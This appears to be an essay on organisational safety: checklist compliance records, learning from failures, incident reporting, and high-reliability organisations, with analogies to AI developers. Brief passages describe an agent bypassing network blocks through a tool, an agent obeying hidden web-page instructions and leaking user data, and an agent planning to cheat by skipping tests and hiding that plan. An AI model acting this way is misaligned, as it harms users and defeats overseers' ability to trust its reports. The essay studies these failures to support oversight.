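The surgical safety checklist shows how much a compliance figure can depend on who fills in the form. The World Health Organization's version, meant for every operation, has 19 items in three parts. Staff confirm details such as the patient's identity and allergies before anaesthesia, pause together before the first incision, and count the instruments before the patient leaves the operating room.

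Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries, from Tanzania to New Zealand. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%. The share of operations in which teams performed all six safety steps the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

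The study had no comparison hospitals, so it could not rule out the effect of other improvements made in the same months. Staff who knew that researchers were counting complications may also have taken more care in general. The hospitals had volunteered, and local teams introduced the checklist with training and encouragement. Deaths fell by nearly half even though more than 40% of operations still lacked at least one of the six steps, so either the checklist also improved teamwork or something else helped.

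Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. Urbach and colleagues (2014) compared operations at 101 hospitals, about 109,000 in the three months before each hospital introduced a checklist and 106,000 in the three months after. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase, so the study could not rule out a useful benefit, but a benefit as large as the one Haynes and colleagues found looks very unlikely in Ontario.

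Almost every Ontario hospital had reported using the checklist in more than 90% of operations. In an editorial published with the study, Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient-safety research, argued that the likely explanation for its result was that many teams hadn't really used the checklist. Other critics thought that three months was too short, or that many of the operations were too safe to show a benefit. A trial in two Norwegian hospitals supports the view that careful introduction matters. Haugen and colleagues (2015) randomised the order in which surgical specialties started using the checklist, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

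A voluntary programme in South Carolina had similar results. By 2013, 14 hospitals had completed it. Haynes and colleagues (2017) found that deaths within 30 days of inpatient surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% in those hospitals but did not fall in the state's 44 others. The hospitals that finished such a demanding programme may have had better managers to begin with, although death rates in the two groups had followed similar trends before it started.

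At an American children's hospital, Levy, Senter and colleagues (2012) observed 142 operations for which the hospital's records showed 100% compliance with the pre-incision part of the surgical checklist. No team completed every item, and the average was 4 out of 13. Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) observed 294 operations in five British hospitals. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in 87% of them, but the final check in only 9%. When they did pause, they communicated all the required information only 55% of the time.

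The records at the children's hospital were not necessarily fraudulent. A nurse who has to tick one box for the whole checklist may think a tick is fair if the team has confirmed the patient's name and the operation. The form has no space for "four out of thirteen", so every administrator who relies on it will see a perfect score. Meyer and Rowan would have called this decoupling, but it may not require any intention to impress outsiders.

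Ontario's experience shows how inaccurate compliance records can lead officials to misjudge a procedure. If paperwork shows near-perfect use of a checklist and patients do no better, a minister could reasonably conclude that the checklist doesn't work and abolish it. But if observers find that teams do only a third of it, the same death rates reflect how hospitals introduced the checklist much more than whether it works. Inaccurate records can also hide failure, as in Gujarat, where auditors' false readings made pollution rules look successful when most plants were breaking them.

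An AI developer that reports a completed evaluation for every release gives the public about as much information as the nurse's tick did. Timestamped computer logs would show how many prompts the testers ran and whether they finished before the approval. Logs can also be wrong, as a broken sensor's readings can, and a team that knows which number counts may run easy prompts to raise it. An observer could sit in on a few evaluations, preferably picked at short notice, to check whether the logs describe real work. Scores that outsiders give AI developers based on published documents also depend on who recorded the conduct and how, so a company with candid records may score lower than one whose forms have only a single box to tick.

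## Studies of how organisations learn from failures and forget

A hospital that finds its surgical teams complete only 4 of 13 checks has only begun to learn. It still has to work out why, change something, and make sure the change lasts after the people responsible for it have left.

Suppose that during a test at an AI developer, an agent reaches an outside website that the network rules should have blocked, and no harm follows. For the company to learn from this, an engineer has to notice the odd line in the log and report it to someone who can act on it. A team has to work out the cause, perhaps that one of the agent's tools bypasses the block. Someone has to change the instructions for setting up test environments, and everyone who sets one up has to learn the new instructions. The company also has to keep the change when it next rebuilds its systems. If each of these six steps succeeded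 80% of the time, independently of the others, only 26% of lessons (0.8⁶) would get through all of them.

Cooke's *Learning from Incidents* (2003) compares learning from incidents to the continuous improvement that Repenning and Sterman studied. If the comparison holds, both probably fail in the same way, because the people responsible for them also have more urgent work. For example, an engineer who should write a log entry may also have environments to review by Friday.

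In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) described how organisations draw conclusions from the past and build them into routines. They also explained how even diligent people can learn the wrong thing. In *superstitious learning*, people believe that an action produced a result when it did not. For example, if agents would escape in only one year out of five anyway, a company that responds to an escape by adding a useless test still has an 80% chance of no escapes the following year, and people will credit the test. In a *competency trap*, people get better results from an inferior method they have practised a lot than from a superior one they hardly know, so they never practise the superior one enough to discover that it is better.

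### Learning from one accident or none

March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991), in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, asked how organisations learn when important events are rare. An organisation can learn more from each event by recording more of its details and asking people with different interests to interpret it. It can also study near misses and imagined or simulated accidents.

A detailed account of one event may convince everyone in a company and still be wrong, so their agreement is poor evidence that they have found the cause. Near misses are also ambiguous. When two airliners come too close and the pilots turn away in time, the airline can conclude that its routes are dangerous or that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions.

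Chris Argyris, who studied how managers learn, distinguished *single-loop learning*, which corrects an error, from *double-loop learning*, which questions the rule or goal that produced it. If a reviewer misses a fault in a training environment, retraining the reviewer is single-loop learning, while asking whether anyone could find such a fault in the time allowed is double-loop learning. That question is harder to raise because somebody senior chose the time limit.

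In *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977), Argyris described a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five employees had known the product was a failure six years before the company stopped making it, but middle managers watered down the bad news before passing it up. More observant staff would not have helped much, because employees had already noticed the problem.

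### What rocket launches suggest

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, tried to measure learning in the orbital launch industry, where failures are frequent and hard to hide. They used more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. A logistic regression, which estimates how factors change the odds of an outcome, indicated that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail again.

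They also estimated how fast the benefit faded. Nobody tested what the engineers remembered. In models of this kind, older experience counts for less, and the statistical fit determines how much less:

*K* this year = *λ* × *K* last year + new experience.

Here *K* is the stock of experience that still affects performance, and *λ* is the share of it that remains after each year. Madsen and Desai estimate *λ* at 89% for failures and 34% for successes. If these rates stay constant, half the benefit of a failure is gone after about six years, and half the benefit of a success after about eight months.

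The 34% deserves less weight than the 89% because Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010). It is hard to estimate how fast learning fades when there is barely any evidence of it. They explain the difference by arguing that failure makes people search for causes and write down what they find. NASA, for example, hardly investigated the insulation that broke off Atlantis in 2002 but investigated Columbia's loss exhaustively a few months later.

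A more serious problem with studies of this type is that their usual method can find learning where there is none. The method predicts each outcome from running totals of earlier successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* applied it to random outcomes generated with a constant 1% risk of failure, and a test that should give a false alarm 5% of the time gave one about half the time.

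A short invented record illustrates part of the reason. Suppose launches 4 and 9 fail and the others succeed. Launches 1 to 4 have no earlier failures, and launches 5 to 9 have one. In each group, the launch that fails is the last, so it has the most earlier successes. Among launches with the same number of past failures, more past success therefore seems to lead to failure. Since the true risk never changes, the regression has to offset this by making past failures appear to reduce risk.

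The researchers then applied the method to American liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. Past deaths seemed to make later patients safer, but the effect was only about half as large as when a computer assigned the deaths at random. Using a better method, which looked only at whether the previous patient had died, the researchers found that the next patient's risk of dying within a day was higher after such a death, about 1.8% instead of 1.1%. Deaths further back made no clear difference.

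That result doesn't show that surgeons fail to learn. Two difficult cases may arrive together, and the records identify the hospital but not the surgeon. The ten previous transplants also cover only about three months at an average centre, which may be too short to rewrite a procedure and retrain staff. But the researchers list *Failing to Learn?* among the studies that use a similar method. Its fading totals and other adjustments may reduce the problem, so its findings could be right, but the 89% figure is too uncertain to plan with.

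### Accidents with several causes

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents teach an airline most. They took all 1,346 accidents and serious incidents that American investigators recorded at 310 airlines from 1983 to 1997, and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They then measured how mixed the causes were:

diversity = −Σ *P* ln *P*,

where *P* is the share of causes in each category. An accident with two mechanical causes and one pilot error scores 0.64. One with a mechanical cause, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

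Airlines whose accidents and incidents over the previous three years had more varied causes later had fewer accidents and incidents. A difference of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures, and the same difference in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. Both are large relative to the average rate of 4.07. The number of past events mattered much less. One additional event was associated with only about 0.04 fewer per 100,000 departures, and airlines with more past pilot errors went on to have slightly more of them.

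Haunschild and Sullivan think that mixed causes make it harder to blame the pilot and stop there. An executive told them about an airline that had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the aircraft. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline investigated further and found that its emphasis on departing on time had led both the pilot and the mechanics to rush. If both accidents had involved de-icing, the airline might only have made its de-icing rule stricter.

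The statistical flaw described above probably matters less here, because Haunschild and Sullivan counted events in a three-year window, which is close to the remedy that *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* recommends. A harder problem to remove is that the number of causes recorded for an accident depends partly on how thoroughly it was investigated. If airlines that cooperate fully with investigators are also better run, their accidents will appear to have more causes and they will have fewer accidents later, even if they learned nothing from the mix of causes.

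The benefit was also absent at the largest carriers. It was concentrated among airlines that flew few types of aircraft, while those with varied fleets improved as the industry gained experience. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that complex organisations are more political and more divided into departments, so information about a complicated accident is less likely to reach everyone who needs it. But industry experience grows with time, so better technology could explain much of the improvement at the big airlines.

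Railroads provide some evidence on when companies learn from others. Baum and Dahlin (2007), in *Aspiration Performance and Railroads’ Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes*, used the accident costs of large American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. A railroad whose accident rate was close to its target benefited more from its own experience. One whose rate was well above or below its target benefited less from its own experience and more from that of other railroads. This fits Cyert and March's idea that people search nearby first and go further only when that isn't enough. It also suggests that an AI developer with what it considers a normal number of incidents will give little attention to a rival's incident report. The study is also on the list of those that use the doubtful method, so this is more a reasonable hypothesis than an established fact.

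### Near misses that look harmless

The experiments on near misses did not settle whether whole organisations learn from them. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) tested this with data on 64 airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to The Enterprise's *BYU study airlines don't learn enough from near-miss incidents*, airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents but learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious.

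The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) quotes Madsen as saying that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry. But The Enterprise cites an estimate that crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68% of flights. No airline can investigate all of these errors, so airlines concentrate on near misses that resemble earlier accidents. This is sensible when the future resembles the past. An AI developer has few accidents to compare with, and a new model may fail in a way that no earlier one did, so the same approach would exclude much of what the developer most needs to examine.

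Organisations forget some lessons because their attention moves elsewhere. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, found that pharmaceutical companies concentrated on safety at the expense of innovation after a serious error. Over time, their attention returned to innovation and they forgot some of what they had learned, until another serious error turned them back towards safety. It is therefore hard to tell yet whether the safety changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made after their incidents in 2026 will last. A company in the safety phase of such a cycle looks the same as one that has changed for good, so an outsider would have to check again after a couple of years without a serious incident.

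### Nurses who fix the problem and move on

Accident statistics start with recorded events, but Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, studied what happens earlier. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and noted each time something went wrong, such as a missing supply or wrong information. In about nine in ten cases, the nurse dealt with the immediate problem but did nothing to stop it from happening again. For example, one nurse who had run out of clean linen took some from another unit, which left that unit with less.

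These workarounds were quick and helped the patient, so nurses saw the problem as over. Tucker and Edmondson attributed them largely to qualities that hospitals encourage. Nurses took pride in solving problems themselves, managers who trusted them to do so stayed away, and staffing was too tight for anyone to spend half an hour finding out why the linen had run out. The fieldwork can't show how common this is in other industries, and nurses may have behaved differently while someone watched. If anything, though, an observer would probably have made them more conscientious about reporting.

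An engineer who sees an agent reach a blocked website could easily work around the problem by restarting the test with the tool disabled. The test then runs properly and the launch stays on schedule, but the next team gets an environment with the same flaw. An AI developer that wants to learn from such events would have to make reporting about as quick as the workaround and give people time to investigate some of the reports.

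Fear of blame is a separate obstacle, because it gives staff good reason not to report failures. Edmondson later asked executives what share of the failures in their organisations were truly blameworthy, and they usually answered 2 to 5%. But they said that their organisations treated 70 to 90% as blameworthy. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* quotes Edmondson's account of these answers.

In the earlier *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Edmondson studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. She expected better-led units to make fewer errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Rates differed about tenfold between units. A second researcher, who did not know the error figures, found that staff in some units discussed mistakes openly while staff in others feared punishment for them. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably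 more willing to report errors and did not necessarily make more. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only eight units and the best nurse managers may also have run those with the sickest patients and the most drugs to give.

### Why more reports can be good news

The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = events × share noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose an AI developer's agents break its network rules 100 times in one year. Staff notice 50 of these violations and report 10. The next year, the company improves its logs and stops blaming the people who report. The agents break the rules 80 times, and staff notice 60 of the violations and report 30. Reports have tripled although violations have fallen by a fifth. A journalist who sees only the reports would conclude that safety had become much worse, and an executive who has promised the board fewer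 incidents could meet that target by discouraging reports again.

In Haunschild and Sullivan's airline data, the accident counts are fairly accurate because accidents are difficult to conceal. But the number of recorded incidents rose substantially after the regulator introduced computerised surveillance in 1984, so the two researchers analysed accidents and incidents separately as well as together.

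A company can check its own figures in a similar way. If reports of trivial events rise while serious events that nobody could hide stay level or fall, people are probably reporting more of what happens, but if both rise, the work has probably become more dangerous. The company could also audit a random sample of logs to estimate how many events went unreported. A rising count still isn't good news by default, since a developer that runs ten times as many agents as last year should expect more events as well as more reports.

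### Protecting people who report

In December 1974 an airliner struck a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made nearly the same mistake and just missed the same high ground. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which began in 1976, aims to pass on such warnings. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system with money from the Federal Aviation Administration, the American aviation regulator. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA reports of anything that seemed unsafe. NASA's analysts may phone them for details. The analysts then remove identifying information and add the report to a public database. If a hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can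 fix it.

Reporters also get limited immunity, which gives pilots a reason to report honest mistakes. If the regulator learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence, provided the violation was inadvertent, they filed the report within ten days, and the regulator has not found them in violation during the previous five years. The immunity does not cover crimes or accidents.

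People clearly use the system, which received roughly 100,000 reports a year before the pandemic, but its effect on accidents is much less certain. Accident rates have fallen since 1976, but they were already falling before then. In figures that Haunschild and Sullivan reproduce, American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in the late 1950s, 9.1 in the early 1970s and 3.8 in the early 1980s. Training, engines and warning systems also improved over those decades, and there is no comparison group of airlines without access to the reporting system.

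There is better evidence that people report more when they are protected. Danish air traffic controllers filed about 15 reports a year until a 2001 law made reporting confidential and free from punishment. By their employer's count, they filed more than 900 the following year. This is a before-and-after comparison, and the law also required controllers to report, but a change this large is unlikely to be chance.

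Even a large number of reports can't show how often something happens, because people choose what to report. Pilots may be especially likely to report mistakes they think the regulator could discover, since immunity is most useful then. The reports are better for finding hazards that nobody had thought of.

### Investigating an AI agent's mistake

Proposals for AI borrow more readily from aviation's methods for investigating incidents than from its protections for people who report them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) draws on a classification that aviation investigators use to trace an accident from an individual's unsafe act back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation. The paper sorts the causes of an AI agent's mistake into three groups. *System factors* include the training data and the software that connects a model to its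 tools. *Contextual factors* include an unclear task or a malicious web page. *Cognitive errors* are failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly.

Suppose an agent reads a web page containing hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The developer may have failed to filter the agent's inputs, and somebody may have given the agent access to data it didn't need for the task. Blaming only the agent's decision would overlook these causes, much like blaming only the pilot for a plane crash. Each cause suggests a different remedy. In another example, a coding agent fails to fix a bug because the connecting software did not show it all the error messages, so retraining the model would not address the cause.

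Telling these causes apart requires records that public incident databases usually lack. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep agents' activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools, and make certain records available to investigators on request. The logs would include the agent's *chain of thought*, the text in which it works through a problem before acting. During one evaluation, an OpenAI agent openly planned in its chain of thought to cheat by skipping tests. But training that penalises such text can lead a model to keep cheating without writing down the plan. Developers therefore face a version of the hospital's problem, in which punishing the evidence of a mistake may remove the evidence without correcting the mistake.

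The three groups have no separate category for supervisors and organisational pressures, as aviation's classification does. An investigator who followed the scheme correctly could find that nobody had filtered the agent's inputs, but never ask whether the launch date had left anyone time to do it. The airline with the de-icing accident would have missed its most useful lesson if it had investigated this way. An easy improvement would be to require companies to also keep records of the schedule, staffing and relevant approvals.

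The protection is harder to copy. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the state can seek penalties if they don't. This gives companies a reason not to hide a clearly critical event, but it gives an engineer no reason to report an odd line in a log. A confidential system run by a body without enforcement powers could cover such events, but removing names would do little to hide the source. Thousands of American pilots could have made a particular mistake on a common type of aircraft, whereas a detailed report about a frontier model's unusual behaviour might fit only one small team at one company.

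## Field studies of high-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, looked for organisations that could easily have had a catastrophe but had not, rather than starting from accidents or incidents. They chose the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Roberts writes in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the project opened with a one-day workshop aboard the carrier Carl Vinson, where managers from all three decided that they faced much the same problems.

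The Berkeley group mostly watched people work. Roberts recalls that formal interviews and questionnaires were of little value because the researchers did not yet know enough about such organisations to write good questions. For the carrier study, they followed the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise, under four captains, from training off California to the South China Sea. Roberts also joined the first sea trials of a third ship. Weick and Roberts later wrote in *Collective Mind in Organizations* (1993) that single visits lasted from four days to three weeks. In that time researchers could see a crew under strain many times, but not how its habits had formed or whether they were weakening.

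### On the flight deck

An aircraft carrier's crew launches and lands planes on a short, moving deck, among live bombs and planes refuelling with their engines running. Many of the crew are about twenty years old. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found that rank and formal orders governed much of life on board but, contrary to their expectations, not flight operations. Events on the deck can move too fast for anyone to consult a superior, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there has a duty to halt flying if they see danger. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor who was wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

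*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991) describes a similar shift in air traffic control. In quiet periods, controllers follow procedure and rank. When traffic builds up, colleagues gather behind the controller whose screen is filling and watch for conflicts, while supervisors help instead of giving orders. In emergencies, people take up roles they have rehearsed. Authority moves to the people with the most relevant knowledge, but in ways that everyone has learned beforehand. This partly reconciles the earlier advice to let skilled people adapt with the seemingly conflicting advice to follow a simple rule when there is no time to think.

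The most thorough checking the researchers saw was on the arresting gear, the cables that stop a landing aircraft. For each landing, separate teams set the gear's four engines by hand to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. As many as a dozen people around the ship may listen as the settings are repeated, mostly for anything that doesn't fit. By April 1987 the Enterprise had recorded 250,000 landings, or about a million settings, and had not lost an aircraft to a reportable setting error.

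Experienced crew guessed that six or seven serious setting errors had occurred in the whole fleet in twenty years, which the researchers converted into a rate of about one in a million. At that rate, a ship would have a 37% chance of completing a million settings without a serious error. The Enterprise's clean record fits the estimate, but it isn't evidence that the Enterprise was better than other carriers. Nobody recorded the errors that crews corrected in time, so the number the listeners caught is also unknown.

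Written rules played a limited part in this. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's manuals "the book of historical errors" because they forbid actions that have already ended badly but give little help with running the ship as a whole. One senior chief said of the formal material that "it rarely helps when you really need it". The crew learn the rest from one another. Almost all of them leave within about forty months, but the knowledge stays because long-serving chief petty officers circulate among similar ships, many officers have served on other carriers, and departures are staggered so that somebody is always there to teach. An AI developer with high turnover could stagger departures fairly easily, but would find it harder to build up a group like the chiefs, who have done one job for many years.

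Diablo Canyon relied much more on written procedures. Paul Schulman studied the plant, and his paper *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993) describes a staff that worked under thousands of them and revised them constantly. People there distrusted colleagues who seemed sure they understood the plant completely. An organisation can therefore have many written rules and a good safety record, at least where the people who use the rules also keep revising them.

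### Two weeks cut from training

The carrier study describes one less favourable case, in which a safety procedure came under production pressure. Before deployment a carrier goes through a "workup", in which the crew practise with single aircraft for weeks and then with gradually more. One ship's workup was cut by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding ocean exercise. They passed the evaluation, but only after the referees had adapted it to compensate, and the researchers thought the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher.

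Although the researchers admired the Navy, it let its schedule reduce preparation, and its examiners then adjusted the exam. Rochlin and colleagues describe it as a "can-do" organisation, reluctant to admit that it isn't ready until the situation is serious. Thirty years later, two Navy destroyers collided with merchant ships within about two months.

The article appeared in the Navy's own journal and recommended protecting training time and keeping experienced staff. The recommendation may well be right, but the researchers, who thanked the Navy as "our gracious host", depended on it for access and reached a conclusion it could use in a budget dispute.

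### The five principles

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld turned these and other case studies into a general account in *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999). According to The Field Guide's summary of the paper, the earlier Berkeley work had catalogued the conditions of reliable organisations, while the paper concentrated on what people in them do from moment to moment. The researchers called the result collective mindfulness and divided it into five processes.

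*Preoccupation with failure* means assuming that something is already wrong and looking for it. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a handout from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, describes people who "assume that each day will be a bad day". On an aircraft carrier, sailors walk the length of the deck in a line, looking for loose objects that an engine could suck in. In a story that Weick and Sutcliffe often tell, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on deck. The commander sent the airborne aircraft to land ashore and held a ceremony the next day to commend the seaman.

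*Reluctance to simplify* means not giving a strange event a familiar label too soon. A team at an AI developer that files an agent's odd network request under "configuration error" will probably stop investigating. If the team first shows the logs to a security engineer and to someone who trained the model, the two may disagree about what happened, and the team can then check the points on which they differ.

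*Sensitivity to operations* means that people keep track of what is happening now, including in jobs next to their own. The listeners on the arresting-gear circuit do this, and so does a release manager who checks each morning which tests have finished instead of waiting for a summary on Friday.

*Commitment to resilience* means preparing for the errors that will still get through. Carrier units normally work below capacity so that they can take over a neighbouring unit's tasks, and most officers can do several jobs besides their own. The Navy does this partly because ships have no room for spare departments.

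In 1999 the fifth process was called *underspecification of structures*. Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed it *deference to expertise*, meaning that a problem goes to whoever knows most about it, whatever their rank. The new name can mislead, because readers may think it means handing decisions to the most eminent specialist. On a flight deck, the expert may be a twenty-year-old who is the only person able to see a loose cable.

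### Accidents that good management cannot prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow had already argued the opposite in *Normal Accidents* (1984), that in some systems serious accidents are bound to happen eventually, however good the managers. These systems are *interactively complex*, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators can't see. They are also *tightly coupled*, meaning that one step follows another quickly and with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may still be very rare.

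His main example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the signal to close had been sent. Other readings led the operators to think the reactor system had too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. They took more than two hours to stop the leak. Each failure was small, and the operators' actions made sense given what the instruments showed.

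Perrow thought that management could not solve this, because complexity and tight coupling call for opposite arrangements, which an organisation can't have at the same time. Operators of a complex system need freedom to investigate whatever puzzles them, but a tightly coupled system leaves no time to investigate, so they need central control and drilled responses. Extra safety devices help less than one might expect, because they add parts that can interact. He therefore recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power, and restricting or improving less dangerous technologies.

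The Berkeley group's shifting authority seems to answer this by letting a carrier use both arrangements at different times, but it depends on someone recognising when to switch. The operators at Three Mile Island might not have recognised it, since they believed for two hours that they were dealing with a different problem.

### Sagan's test in the nuclear archives

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views by studying the American nuclear forces. He chose them because their disciplined staff, generous budgets, many layers of backup and lack of any recorded accidental nuclear detonation seemed to favour the optimists. If Perrow's view explained events even there, it would deserve to be taken seriously elsewhere. Sagan searched military archives, many of them newly declassified, for near misses absent from the public record.

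Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* describes many close calls involving US nuclear weapons. One night in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin the wrong bell rang, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed interceptors, believing that a war had started. An officer drove towards the runway to stop them.

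Another case shows how redundancy, which the Berkeley researchers admired, can create a new risk of the failure it is meant to prevent. American commanders worried that a broken link to the early-warning radar at Thule, in Greenland, might look like a Soviet attack on the station. They kept a bomber in the air nearby so that its crew could report whether the station was still there. In 1968 the bomber crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs on board. If one of the bombs had gone off, or the aircraft had hit the radar, commanders could have concluded that the Soviet Union had destroyed the station.

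Sagan also doubted that the forces learned much from such events. Commanders had careers and budgets to protect, so they tended to blame individuals or report that the safeguards had worked, and secrecy kept outsiders from objecting.

Sagan's evidence shows that many dangerous events occurred, but none led to a nuclear explosion. Supporters of the Berkeley view can credit the officer in the car, while supporters of Perrow can attribute his intervention to luck. The case of two airliners that turn away in time is ambiguous in the same way. Sagan's archival evidence does, however, undermine the idea that a clean public record means little went wrong.

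La Porte replied in *A Strawman Speaks Up* (1994) that the Berkeley group had never claimed good management could prevent every serious accident. It had described how some unusual organisations work, which he saw as complementing Perrow's argument. The reply is fair to the 1987 article, which treats Perrow with respect and calls its own conclusions preliminary. But this narrower claim is less useful to a manager, because a description of well-performing organisations can't show that their habits caused the performance. Roberts concedes that most research in the field still begins by picking organisations that researchers think are, or should be, reliable. This method would have excluded a carrier with equally busy radio circuits and a worse record.

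She also points out that the group studied only parts of organisations, such as flight operations, and knew little of their history. Some of the practices it saw may have served no purpose. She gives the example of an apocryphal army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his fist clenched. A veteran eventually explained that the man's job had been to hold the horses, which the crew no longer had.

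### Could any observation settle it?

Each side can explain away cases that seem to contradict its view. When a reliable organisation has an accident, its admirers can say that it had already stopped being reliable. APSF (2003), a newsletter on safety in anaesthesia, gave this explanation for the submarine Greeneville, which surfaced under a Japanese training ship in 2001. Crew members had not questioned their commander, although their jobs required it, and the newsletter said the submarine went from high to low reliability "in a matter of hours". When a complex system runs for decades without disaster, Perrow's followers can say that its accident has not happened yet, or that the system was less complex than it looked.

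For a fairer test, researchers would select organisations before looking at their accident records. One set of raters would score how complex and tightly coupled the technology was, another would score the five processes, and researchers would then count accidents for some years. If well-run plants had fewer accidents than badly run plants of the same design, that would suggest management matters. Researchers could probably run such a test for minor accidents.

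Perrow's stronger claim, that some risk remains under the best management, is nearly impossible to test this way. Suppose the best-run reactors have one severe accident in 10,000 years of operation. By the rule of three from the shuttle calculation, showing that the rate is below even this level would take about 30,000 reactor-years without a severe accident. The world's 400 or so reactors would take 75 years to accumulate that record, if all were run equally well.

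Perrow's argument also suggests loosening the coupling between a system's parts, which an AI developer can partly do. A developer that first releases a model to a few hundred customers, and can withdraw it within minutes, has time to discover unexpected interactions. It can no longer withdraw the model once it has published the weights.

### Hospitals that tried to copy them

Hospitals have gone furthest in trying to become high-reliability organisations. Cincinnati Children's Hospital set out to cut serious safety events by 80% within four years. It trained staff in preventing errors, changed how it investigated causes and publicised the lessons. Muething and colleagues (2012), who worked there, reported that the rate fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per 10,000 adjusted patient-days and that the average gap between events grew from 19 to 55 days.

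Genesis Health System, which serves five hospitals in Iowa, reported that its rate of serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. It counted an event as serious if a departure from the accepted standard of care reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm.

These are before-and-after comparisons, and the hospitals counted the events themselves. At Genesis, a member of staff had to report the event, and a risk specialist had to judge that it might have harmed someone and ask the chief medical officer for an investigation. Genesis had no formal process for training doctors to file reports, so most told a nurse. An event could go uncounted at any of these steps. A programme that encourages reporting should raise the count, which makes the fall more impressive. But "departed from the accepted standard" leaves room for judgement, and a committee with a target may come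 to apply it more strictly without noticing. At Cincinnati, reclassifying a dozen events a year would have been enough to produce the whole improvement. There is no evidence that this happened, but the published rates can't rule it out. Outside reviewers could check by classifying a random sample of old and new cases without knowing the year.

A comparison group can also change a study's conclusion. The Safer Patients Initiative was a British programme that worked on leadership, culture and clinical practice across whole hospitals, though it did not follow the five principles as such. Benning and colleagues (2011) compared nine English hospitals in its second phase with nine similar ones outside it. Care improved in many respects in both groups, and they found little additional effect from the programme. If they had studied only the nine participating hospitals, the programme would have looked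 successful. Many hospitals were working on safety in those years, which may also explain some of the American improvement.

Specialists have been fairly cautious. *High reliability organising in healthcare*, by Myers and Sutcliffe, is subtitled "still a long way left to go". Roberts (2018) and her co-authors expected large integrated health systems to have to work very differently from the organisations in the original studies. She also finds it disconcerting that "HRO" has become a marketing label, since a hospital that thinks it has earned the title may stop worrying.

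### Whether AI developers can copy them

None of the three organisations the Berkeley group studied had a rival that could take its customers during a pause. The Navy and the air traffic system belong to the government, and Diablo Canyon belongs to a regulated utility. Under Rochlin's defining criteria, which Roberts reproduces, a high-reliability organisation must stay safe to be allowed to continue, and people notice and criticise any decline almost immediately. AI developers have faced little of this pressure so far, and outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer's evaluation was shorter this year than last. If outside pressure made the crews and controllers so careful, a company that copies their habits without facing the same pressure may not keep them for long.

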